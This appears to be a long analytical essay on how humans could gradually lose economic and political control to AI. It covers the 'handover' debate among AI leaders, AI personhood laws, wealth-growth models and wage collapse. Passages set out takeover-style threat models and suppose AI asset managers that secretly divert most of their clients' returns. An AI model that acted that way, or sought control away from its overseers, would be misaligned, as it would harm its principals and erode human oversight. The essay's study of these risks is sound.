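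Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, takes this much further in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that gives his own views. Ball imagines a company that needs almost no human labour. Its AIs do research, negotiate contracts, decide where to invest and manufacture products, all better than humans could even with AI assistance. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. Once this has happened across the world economy, humans no longer direct it, and markets may come to serve machines' demand as much as people's. As in other accounts of gradual disempowerment, this can happen without any AI rebelling or any owner wanting it.

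How far this goes depends on what human checks are worth. A firm that cares only about profit will keep a human check on a decision if

e × q × L > c

where e is the chance that the AI has made a mistake, q is the chance that the human notices and corrects it, L is what the mistake would cost and c is the cost of checking, including the delay. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the human catches half of its mistakes, and each mistake costs $10,000. Checking then saves $100 per decision, and is worthwhile if it costs $40. Now suppose the AI improves until it is wrong 0.5% of the time, and the mistakes that remain are so subtle that the human catches only a fifth of them. Checking now saves $10 and still costs $40, so the firm drops it. Faster competitors make things worse by raising the cost of delay.

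These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Ball's story fits small decisions better than large ones. With the same improved AI, checking a decision that could lose $1 million would still save $1,000. A firm might therefore keep people in charge of mergers and new factories long after it had stopped checking its prices and suppliers. A law that made owners pay in full for the harm their AIs did to other people would also raise L, so more human checks would pay for themselves.

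Owners can in principle take back control by replacing the AI, selling the business or shutting it down, which is an important difference from a company with no human owners. But by then the firm may employ nobody who knows how to run it, and an owner who put humans back in charge would lose ground to competitors that kept AI in charge. Directors who stopped supervising altogether could breach their duties to the company, but the shareholders, who are best placed to sue them, are making money from the arrangement.

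It isn't clear how close any company is to this. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), Anthropic said in June that its AI, Claude, was responsible for more than 80% of the code the company accepted. That is a lot of delegated work, but writing code is different from deciding what to build. In the same article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun points to driving and robotics as evidence that current systems still fail at many routine tasks. Ball's company also has to manufacture things, so the limits of robotics could hold it back for some time after AIs had taken over the office work.

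### The handover dispute

Ball's title refers to the belief that humans will inevitably give up their primacy over world affairs. He considers this belief widespread, though mostly unspoken, among people who think about advanced AI. Some of them welcome the prospect and others are resigned to it. Ball rejects the belief, but admits that it is hard to describe how humans could stay in charge alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. He also considers the objection that humans have nothing to give up because nobody controls the world today. He agrees that no single "we" decides what happens, but thinks it still matters that no other species seriously competes with humans for control of resources.

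The argument became public in November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that the same reasoning would apply to any decision an AI makes demonstrably better. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often called for human control of AI, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

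Amodei then denied the charge himself, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted at length in his newsletter, thezvi. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". He doubts the claim, made by defenders of autocracy since antiquity, that autocracy makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and thinks that even if it were true, it would not excuse giving up self-government. He applies the same argument to rule by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular jobs on its own, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He sees large benefits in such uses, but also thinks that society may need to slow or stop some of them to give people time to adapt, and that it would not be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

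Some of Amodei's earlier remarks, which Mills collected, fit this distinction well. In February he said that society should want to turn safety-critical cases over to AI, and that there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse. A possibility he raised in a 2024 essay fits less well, because it would have AI systems do much of what governments do. He described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans.

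Executives at other companies rejected a handover too, for different reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI treated it as a choice people should refuse, however capable AI becomes. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, worried that people might lose the choice, because AIs that build their own successors could improve too fast for anyone to steer. Elon Musk sounded more resigned. He repeated his old prediction that humans will be "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent machines, though he supports using technology to enhance the human brain.

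Among researchers, Jan Leike disavowed the consensus that Ball described. Boaz Barak proposed using trusted AIs to monitor other AIs so that humans could stay in control, but thought the world was not on course to succeed. Mowshowitz doubts that any of them has a workable alternative. He thinks every plan that involves building superintelligence amounts to a handover or something worse, and that the only alternative is not to build it.

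Hardly anyone in this dispute openly defends giving AI political authority, but Ball's company doesn't need it. Its owners only have to delegate the kind of work that Amodei is willing, with reservations, to let AI do. Allocating capital is a job like designing a drug, and if AIs did it for most large firms, they would be making many of the decisions that shape an economy without anyone having agreed to a handover. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon made a similar point about incentives, saying that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but the organisations that succeed are the ones that give more and more of themselves to AI.

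### What personhood bans cover

Several American states have passed or proposed laws to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. If the bill has not passed when the legislature's two-year session ends at the close of 2026, it will have to be reintroduced.

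All three measures are aimed at the direct route that Barnett favours, in which AIs receive legal personhood. The laws in Idaho and Utah would stop a court or agency from declaring that an AI can own a house. They do much less to restrict Bayern's companies, because the LLC is the legal person and the software is its property. A hostile judge might call the LLC a front for an AI and refuse to recognise it, but neither law clearly requires this.

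Ohio's bill comes closer, because its ban on AI managers would rule out the plainest version of the scheme, in which the company's papers name the software as its manager. The ban would also hinder A-corps. It is less clear whether it would cover a company whose operating agreement requires a human manager to do whatever the software recommends. A founder could also form the company in another state and do business in Ohio from there.

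None of the three prevents an AI from having de facto control. A director who approves every recommendation an AI makes, without reading any of them, is still a human director, and the property still belongs to the company's shareholders. To prevent this, a legislature would have to require humans to make certain decisions themselves and find a way to check that they had done more than sign off on the AI's recommendations.

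## How can the human share of wealth shrink when every trade is voluntary?

Suppose a woman has $900 and an AI-run company with no human owner has $100. They agree on a trade that creates $120 of new value, of which she gets $20 and the company gets $100. Both end up richer, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 90% to about 82%. She would have needed $108 of the $120 to keep her share at 90%.

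A group that owns nearly everything must therefore capture nearly all the gains from trade to keep its share of wealth, and voluntary exchange doesn't make that likely. People accept a trade if it leaves them better off than refusing. If the woman turned the company down because it stood to gain more than she did, she would be $20 worse off than if she had sold, and the company could look for another seller.

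Over longer periods, the human share depends on how fast each side's wealth grows. Suppose humans start with 99 units of wealth, which grow 5% a year after consumption, and AIs start with 1 unit, which grows 25% a year. In the first year humans gain 4.95 units and AIs gain 0.25. Humans receive 95% of the new wealth, but their share still falls slightly. After about 26 years the two sides own equal amounts, and humans are 3.6 times richer than at the start. After 50 years humans are 11 times richer than at the start but own only about 1.6% of all wealth.

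In general, if humans start with H and AIs with A, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth after t years is

(A/H) × ((1 + AI growth rate) / (1 + human growth rate))^t

If the growth rates are equal, the second bracket is 1 and the ratio never changes, however much the two sides trade. Small gaps also take a very long time to matter:

| AI growth rate (humans grow at 5%) | Years until AIs own half, starting from 1% |
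|---|---|
| 5% | never |
| 6% | 485 |
| 10% | 99 |
| 25% | 26 |

The starting amount matters less. If AIs began with 0.01% of all wealth instead of 1%, their wealth would still equal humans' in about 53 years if it grew 25% a year. But AIs have to own something to begin with, and their wealth has to keep growing faster than humans' wealth.

A large gap in growth rates is also hard to sustain. Once AIs own most of the wealth, their wealth can grow 25% a year only if the whole economy grows nearly that fast. If a shortage of land or energy limited the economy to 6% annual growth while human wealth grew 5%, the human share would halve only about every 73 years.

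### What could open a gap

Most people build wealth by saving from their wages. If their labour becomes nearly worthless, their wealth can grow only by what their assets earn minus what they spend. Suppose everyone's investments return 25% a year. A person with $100,000 and living costs of $20,000 a year will see their wealth grow by 5%. An AI with the same $100,000, earning 25% after its running costs, can reinvest all its earnings and grow by the full 25%. A person with $10 million who also spends $20,000 grows their wealth by 24.8%, almost as fast as the AI. Living costs hold back the poor much more than the rich, and many people have nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* (late 2025) argues that once nearly all income comes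 from investments, people who persistently save more will pull further and further ahead of everyone else.

The same could happen between humans and AIs. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and fellow economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, Patel suggested that selection will favour AIs, or firms that contain them, that use their resources to grow. An AI that spent its money on human-made goods would fall behind one that spent it only on more computing power. This doesn't require any AI to be dangerously misaligned. Some very rich people already behave this way, reinvesting almost everything they have.

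Even investors with identical information can end up with very different wealth if they take different amounts of risk. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 30% each year, and cash earns nothing. Someone who always keeps a fifth of their money in it will see their wealth grow about 1.7% a year in the long run. Keeping two-thirds in it raises growth to about 3.3%, the highest rate possible here. Putting in everything lowers growth to 2.5%, because large losses take so long to recover from. The two-thirds share comes from the Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. An AI may find the rule easier to follow than a pensioner would, because it has no living expenses to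 cover.

Fees could also transfer wealth to AIs, even if humans owned everything at the start. Suppose people pay AI managers a fixed fraction f of their investment returns, and the AIs keep these fees and reinvest them equally well. If nobody consumes anything, then by the time the economy has grown to M times its original size, the human share is

M^(−f)

After thousandfold growth, a fee of 1% of returns would leave humans with 93% of all wealth. A 10% fee would leave them with half, and a 50% fee with about 3%. Even with the 50% fee, human wealth would still have grown more than thirtyfold, so people might happily keep paying it.

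But the human share shrinks only if the AIs can keep the fees. If a bank with human shareholders runs the AI managers, the money only moves from some humans to others. And if many equally good AI managers compete for clients, fees should fall to roughly the cost of running them.

### Landowners and industrialists

Owners can also lose ground when the most valuable kinds of property change. Before the industrial revolution, landed aristocracies owned most of the productive wealth in much of Europe. They had plenty of money to invest in railways and factories, and in many countries they also controlled the government. Yet within a century or two they had become a minor economic force in most industrial countries, often without a violent revolution.

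Factories could earn much more than farmland and expand much faster. Many industrialists started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists the most they would have paid for the land. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a farmer's rent to take most of it. He knew much less about what a mill would earn on the same site, and he had to compete with other landlords for the tenant, so the industrialist paid the market rent and kept the remaining profit.

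Today's owners might make the same mistake with robots, computing power or kinds of company that don't exist yet. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation will make an ordinary house much more valuable.

The usual protection against investing in the wrong industry is an index fund, which holds a small piece of every company on a list. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends index funds over guessing which AI companies will win. It notes that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet did little for Yahoo. An investor can do extremely well without picking the winner if AI makes the economy grow by orders of magnitude.

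But index funds mostly hold public companies. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. They think it will probably keep rising, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. If private firms grew at 25% a year and public ones at 10%, and no private firm ever listed, public companies would fall from 81% of corporate capital to about 25% in twenty years. Someone who owned every public company would miss most of the growth. The actual loss would be smaller, because private firms sometimes list and public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

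The landowners' decline shows that a dominant group can lose its share of wealth without anyone stealing from it. However, they lost it to the people who owned the factories, not to the machines, so this history is poor evidence that AIs will end up with the money.

### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that Kulveit and colleagues were too quick to conclude that humans would lose economic power if they lost their wages. If people no longer earn wages, some of them will still own the capital, which will produce a great deal of income. If AIs earn no wages either, all income comes from capital and goes to humans, so the human share stays the same.

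Davidson also doubts that competition would push people to let AIs own things. A company that must wait for a human to approve every decision may lose to one that doesn't, but an owner can avoid this by telling their AIs to make as much money as possible without checking in. The company then moves at full AI speed, and the owner still owns the proceeds.

Human owners also don't need to understand the new economy. They could let AIs that invest better than any human manage their money, much as venture capitalists do for clients today. This addresses the landowners' problem better than an index fund does, because a good adviser would move the money into new industries as they appeared. Davidson thinks this would fail only if the AIs were fairly seriously misaligned.

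He has two further defences in case AIs do earn wages. First, more AIs are easy to make. As long as an AI can earn more than it costs to run, someone will add another copy, until wages barely cover the cost of computing power. The AIs would then have nothing left to save, and the owners of the computers would collect the money. Second, if AIs somehow earned more than that, humans could tax their income at over 50% and share out the proceeds.

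Davidson concludes that full automation points strongly towards economic power concentrating in a few human hands, but not towards all humans losing it.

### Ways the objection could fail

The obvious way for the human share to shrink is for AIs to own capital. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if the law lets them, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to AIs instructed to seek them. Companies without human members could already give AIs a small start, and some people want to grant them property rights outright. Davidson is right that competition alone doesn't force owners to give AIs capital, but a few willing founders would be enough to start the process.

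But AIs that start with little wealth can increase their share only if their wealth grows faster than humans' does, and a human can give the same instruction to the same AI and reinvest the profits. One commenter on Davidson's post noted that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Another replied that this barrier would hold back most AIs at least as much. It favours investors who already have access, and for now those are humans.

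Davidson's claim about AI wages is weaker. The commenter who had raised the investment barrier said the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, because competition should make their costs equal to their revenue. Some companies still earn more than their costs because they have economies of scale or a network of users that rivals can't copy. Even a 1% profit on money that turns over every month compounds to nearly 13% a year. Davidson granted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but he expected them to come close.

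Taxes could do a lot to protect the human share of wealth if governments kept collecting them. In the earlier example, AIs earn 25% and human wealth grows at 5%. If a government took half of what AIs earn and gave it to humans, and they invested all of it, their share would eventually level off at 62.5% instead of falling towards zero. If they spent it all, AIs would still own half of everything after about 67 years. Kulveit replied to Davidson that taxes and property rights both depend on the state, so people would have to rely more on the state once they had no wages.

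Humans could also lose wealth to AIs that manage it for their own benefit. Davidson imagines a world in which people can compete only by using AIs that pass on a little value and divert more than 99% to their own ends. People get used to this and come to think that the AIs' projects are as good a use of resources as any. He finds the story coherent but unlikely. One difficulty is that a manager that kept 99% of the return would have to earn 1,000% a year to match an honest one that earned its client 10%. The case would count as lawful displacement if the client knowingly accepted the high fee, but not if the manager hid what it was taking, which would be close to embezzlement.

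Owners might also sell future ownership of their assets. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested in the same discussion that people could accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over everything they own. This would resemble a deal in which an elderly homeowner gets an income for life and the lender then gets the house. At an interest rate of 5%, the right to take over a $1 million asset in a hundred years is worth only about $7,600 today. At that price, AIs with 1% of all wealth could afford the right to take over everything humans own now. Humans who cared about their descendants would refuse to sell, and patient human investors would bid against the AIs. People who expected to live for centuries would also demand a much higher price. But everyone who sold would do so freely, and the transfer would require no fraud or misalignment.

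### Title without control

Humans might also keep legal title while AIs make all the decisions. Kulveit compares this to Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the king's name although the king no longer decides how to spend it. Another commenter on Davidson's post objected that British kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, James II's opponents deposed him, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. The monarchy is therefore a poor precedent for a lawful loss of control.

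Humans who keep ownership of capital also keep their economic share, but what that ownership is worth to them may depend on whether they control the capital. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, distinguish between receiving income from capital and controlling it. A person who lives on a government payment may have plenty of income but no say over the companies that fund it.

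This matters most if AI managers reinvest everything and never pay a dividend. A single shareholder who wanted money could sell shares to someone else, but humans as a group would only be selling to one another. They can turn their wealth into food and houses only if the economy produces them, so somebody eventually has to tell the managers to make them. Davidson's objection holds as long as shareholders can give that order and have it obeyed.

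### A few humans or none

The outcome changes greatly if even some people save at the same rate as the AIs. Suppose that 9 of the 99 human units in the original example belong to people who reinvest nearly everything, so their wealth also grows at 25%. After 50 years, humans own about 90% of all wealth instead of 1.6%. But nearly all of that belongs to the big savers, and everyone else owns about 0.15% of all wealth.

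Here wealth is becoming concentrated among humans rather than AIs displacing them. The distinction may be little comfort to the people with 0.15%, though they are still 11 times richer than before. It matters for choosing a remedy, because a tax on large fortunes might help them, while a law against AIs owning property would not.

Trammell and Patel think full automation would lead to extreme inequality without heavy redistribution. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. They suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. With unequal saving and returns, inequality would keep rising.

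*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a milder version. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was when AI took over. The post lists several things that could change this, including taxes passed by voters who resent immortal, unemployed plutocrats. People with equally good advice would also still differ in saving, appetite for risk and access to private companies, so a completely fixed distribution seems unlikely.

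Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel assume humans will remain the owners. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Davidson. But rejecting that assumption doesn't show that humans will lose ownership. AIs would still have to acquire property and then grow their wealth faster than the thriftiest humans, who would be using the same technology.

### Labour's share of income

How much this matters to ordinary people depends on wages. The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. The lower it is, the more each person's income depends on what they own, even if humans own all the capital.

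Labor's share of income hasn't collapsed so far. In the June 2026 interview, Patel put it at about 60%, and Imas said he was surprised it had stayed so high through two centuries of automation. Economists disagree about whether it has slipped in recent decades. Hubmer (2023) finds a fall in the United States, but Imas cited a paper by Atkinson that finds none once the accounting rules are held constant. Imas also saw almost no sign of AI in overall employment, apart from perhaps slower growth in jobs for junior software developers. The share of Americans of prime working age with a job was the highest since 2000.

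Adding machines has tended to make workers more valuable, partly because nobody has yet automated any product completely. People still have to build, supply and run the machines. Trammell pointed out in the interview that about half the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour, counting everyone along the supply chain. He and Patel think that will change when machines can do all of this work.

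Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen then. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, assumes that computers could do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. The model distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which doesn't. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps with some humans alongside them, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

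Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and A is how much output each unit of computing power produces. Workers earn what it would cost to replace them with computers, so wages don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy. The labour share is H/(Q + H). It is one half when computers can do as much as all humans put together, and 1% when they can do 99 times as much.

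Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. The proof fails if workers must compete with computers for land or energy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, criticise several of these assumptions. Scarce minerals could limit growth even if AGI could do every job. Some work, such as professional sport, is valuable because humans do it. They also doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, even if full automation would leave workers better off than no automation. They question whether computing power will keep growing, since annual improvements in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018. But they report that better algorithms had the same effect on language models between 2014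 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation. Their objections are better reasons to expect a slow or uneven transition than to expect labour to keep its share forever.

Workers would keep a share of income if there were an essential job that machines could never do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows this for an economy with a standard Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output depends on cognitive work raised to the power 1 − β and physical work raised to the power β. If computers do all the cognitive work but humans remain essential to the physical work, the labour share settles at β. With β at 0.3, workers would receive 30% of income however large the economy became. The result is sound, but it requires robots to fail permanently at some essential task, which Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out.

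Scarcity of an input such as land or energy, whose supply can't keep up with demand, can hurt workers. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy in which a fixed input receives 10% of income and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period. Some tasks always remain for humans, and without the fixed input wages could rise indefinitely. With it, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce, because the fixed input slows the accumulation of machines and automation eventually outpaces that accumulation. The owners of the scarce input, who today are human, do well in such an economy.

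In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that Trammell and Patel skip the possibility that capital's share rises to 50%, 60% or even 70% and stops there. For labour's share to reach zero, he says, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything or capital must accumulate forever. People will keep investing only if the return covers depreciation plus the 3–5% a year they want for waiting. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete faster, which raises depreciation. Suppose a $100 robot earns $30 a year. If it loses $10 in value each year, the owner makes $20 and will want more robots. If better models raise that loss to $26, the owner makes only $4 and may stop buying them.

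Albrecht is right that a rising capital share needn't reach 100%. He is less convincing when he argues that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however much capital there was. In Restrepo's model, people and computers are perfect substitutes, yet workers still earn what it would cost to replace them. Their share disappears only because computing power keeps growing. So both of Albrecht's routes depend on continued accumulation, which in turn depends on how productive the machines are and how quickly they become obsolete.

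### Would people pay for people?

Wages might also hold up because customers want a human involved. Imas calls work of this kind the relational sector and expects it to include many jobs in which machines do most of the tasks, such as that of a doctor who mainly delivers diagnoses and comforts patients. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print if a human had made it. The premium shrank when they learned that there were 500 copies.

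Trammell examined the idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines people whose satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

These people could get by without human services, which can never give them more than a tenth of what machines can. But the supply of human services is fixed, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. With L fixed at 1, labour's share of spending rises from about 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

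Trammell still expects the labour share to fall in the long run, because inventors keep creating new things to want. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers, but they bought new goods such as cars and phones instead. Human services also take up customers' time, which becomes more valuable as machine-made entertainment improves. Most importantly for the human share, people who never tire of accumulating capital will end up with most of the wealth, and they will spend very little of it on human services.

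Trammell's forecast could be wrong, since nobody has good data on how much people will pay for human service once machines can do everything else. But even a thriving relational sector might not protect the human share if AIs own property. Patel observed that people would spend part of their income on machine-made goods, while the machine economy would have no reason to buy a human barista's coffee. The money spent on machine-made goods returns to humans as profit only if humans own the machines. If AIs own them, humans would have to keep paying from a shrinking share of the world's wealth or find something else that AIs want to buy.

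## Could people lose the means to live without any right being violated?

The economist Amartya Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, argued that people starve when they can no longer get enough food by lawful means, and that this can happen while food is plentiful. His explanation of famine began with what each person owns and what they can get for it, rather than with a fall in the food supply, as most earlier explanations had.

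A person's endowment is everything they own, including their ability to work. Their exchange entitlement is the set of all combinations of goods they could lawfully get for that endowment by trading or producing, counting the benefits the state owes them and the taxes they owe. If none of those combinations includes enough food, their entitlement has failed, and they will starve unless somebody gives them food or they steal it.

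For someone with only one thing to sell, Sen reduces this to

food = q × p / p_f

where q is the amount they sell, p is its price and p_f is the price of food. A basket-maker who sells ten baskets a week at $5 each can buy 50 kg of rice at $1 a kilo. If rice goes up to $10, the same ten baskets buy 5 kg. The basket-maker is just as skilled as before and nobody has taken anything from her. A farmer who eats his own rice is safe from the price rise, though not from a failed harvest.

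Sen deliberately left looting out of the theory because entitlement covers only what people can get lawfully. He thought this left out little, because starvation deaths "can reflect legality with a vengeance". He wrote that most recent famines had happened in societies with law and order, and that nothing illegal had led to the starvation.

### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about 1.5 million people by the official estimate and about three million by his. The official inquiry blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone in October 1942 and a fungal disease had damaged the winter crop, and Japan's occupation of Burma had cut off imports from there.

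Sen added up the harvests and imports and found that the rice supply for 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After he included wheat and allowed for population growth, there was about 9% more food per head than in 1941. There was still about 7% more when he left out the unusually large imports of late 1943, which came after starvation had peaked.

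Labourers' purchasing power had changed far more. In the district of Birbhum, a male labourer's daily wage rose by 35% between December 1941 and May 1943, while the price of rice more than quintupled. The amount of rice a day's pay could buy fell from about 2.5 kg to about 0.6 kg. Barbers did even worse, as by the summer of 1943 the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as it had in December 1941.

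Sen called the Bengal famine of 1943 a boom famine. War spending had raised incomes in and around Calcutta, where the government and employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. From March 1943 the government was also buying rice in the countryside at market prices. Rural labourers' wages lagged far behind, so they couldn't compete with these buyers. In a small model of the process, Sen showed that if the food supply is fixed and city workers receive a larger guaranteed ration, the price of food rises and rural labourers on a fixed money wage can afford less.

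Bengal is an imperfect example of lawful starvation, because the government had set a maximum price for rice and some traders presumably broke the law by charging more. But people died in front of well-stocked shops that the state was protecting. District officers who reported a rise in property crime that March mentioned frequent looting of rice, presumably by hungry people.

Several economists and historians dispute Sen's account. In *The Bengal Famine*, the economist Peter Bowbrick blames the famine mainly on the cyclone, the crop disease and the poor harvest, and notes that rural prices doubled within a month of that harvest. He also considers Sen's theory dangerous, presumably because a government that believes there is enough food may not import any.

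Sen's argument depends heavily on crop statistics that he admits people had long criticised. If the estimate for 1943 was 7% too high relative to 1941, the two years had equal amounts of food per head. But 1941 had no famine, so the error would have to be considerably larger for a shortage to explain the famine of 1943. Nobody has good data on how much rice was left over from earlier harvests either, so Sen averaged supply over two and three years, which is reasonable but indirect.

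If the critics are right, Bengal is weaker evidence that people can starve while food is plentiful. But a shortage doesn't determine who goes without, and Sen's wage figures help explain why rural labourers died while most of Calcutta's workers ate. His case also rests on the Ethiopian famine of 1973 and the Bangladeshi famine of 1974. He found no significant fall in food per head in either, and in both countries some food left the famine areas for places where buyers could pay more.

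### What comparative advantage guarantees

Most people's main endowment is their labour, so in Sen's formula q is their hours worked and p is their hourly wage. Optimists about wages often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain from trade if each specialises in whatever it gives up least to produce. This holds even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 20 reports or cook 10 meals, and a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. The person should therefore cook. If they swap one meal for one report, an hour of cooking gets the person two reports instead of one, and the AI gives up two reports instead of four to get two meals.

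Now suppose an hour of the AI's time costs $100. The AI cooks two meals in 12 minutes, which costs $20, so a person who takes an hour to cook them can charge up to $20. If the price of the AI falls to $1 an hour, the person can charge at most 20 cents. Their relative abilities haven't changed. Cooking is still the person's best job, since writing reports would pay 5 cents an hour, and both sides still gain from the trade at any wage below 20 cents. But ten hours of work bring in no more than $2, which may not buy a day's food.

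Barnett also argues in his Epoch AI article that it isn't reassuring that some job will always exist, because anyone can find a job if they will accept an arbitrarily low wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* likewise argues that the principle of comparative advantage doesn't predict the level of wages, the number of jobs or who gets most of the gains.

The principle also only compares trade with no trade. Someone with a farm can turn down a bad wage and grow their own food, which people without land can't do. Restrepo's proof that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI has the same weakness. He imagines a few workers leaving to produce things the old way in a zone without AI. They could earn their old wages there, so employers outside would have to pay at least as much. That works only if the zone can still get land and energy as cheaply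 as before. Restrepo replies in a footnote that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise, and that humans own the land too. That may be true of humans as a group, but tenants don't receive the income from the land they rent.

### How far could wages fall?

Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He reasons that AIs could at first multiply much faster than the factories and railways they work with, so each extra worker, human or AI, would add less output than the last. Better technology could outweigh this effect for many years and even raise wages.

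He doesn't think technological progress can keep wages up forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, limited land and energy will push wages down, as they did before the industrial revolution. Wages had a floor then, because if they fell too low, workers died and the shortage of labor pushed wages back up. If AIs can replace the workers who die, the floor becomes the cost of running an AI, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

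The simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* suggest that wages could fall suddenly. If machines learn to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, while the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of tasks remains that only humans can do. Wages collapse there too, then recover from about the ninth year as capital accumulates and labour becomes scarce again. That recovery would be too late for someone who had no savings and couldn't eat in the meantime.

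A wage collapse in these simulations doesn't necessarily mean starvation, because wages fall to what a unit of capital earns and the model has no minimum cost of living to compare them with. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could rise again if AI speeds up research enough, though they expect fixed resources to eventually limit both production and research. People could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh calculate that holding back automation more generally would keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output it could otherwise have produced.

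### Would computing power stay scarce?

The economist Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but points out that computing power will always be limited. Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it for an hour-long appointment produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so it makes sense to hire the human.

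His argument depends on the price of computing. In his example, a human doctor does in an hour what the AI could do with a fifth of its computing. If all of that computing costs $2,000, a fifth costs $400. That is more than the $200 of value the work would create, so the AI isn't worth using and the doctor could earn up to $200. But if chips become so plentiful that the best remaining use for the same computing is worth only $100, replacing the doctor costs $20, and she can't charge more than that.

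Smith answers that this won't happen, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable things to do with AI. He may be right that the price never reaches zero, and in Restrepo's model it doesn't. But neither argument shows that the price will stay high enough for a person to live on.

A shortage of computing power could still protect wages for a long time. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second, and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. On those figures, matching eight billion brains would require 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power. If computing power doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years. The comparison is crude, because AI can already do some work with much less computing than a brain uses.

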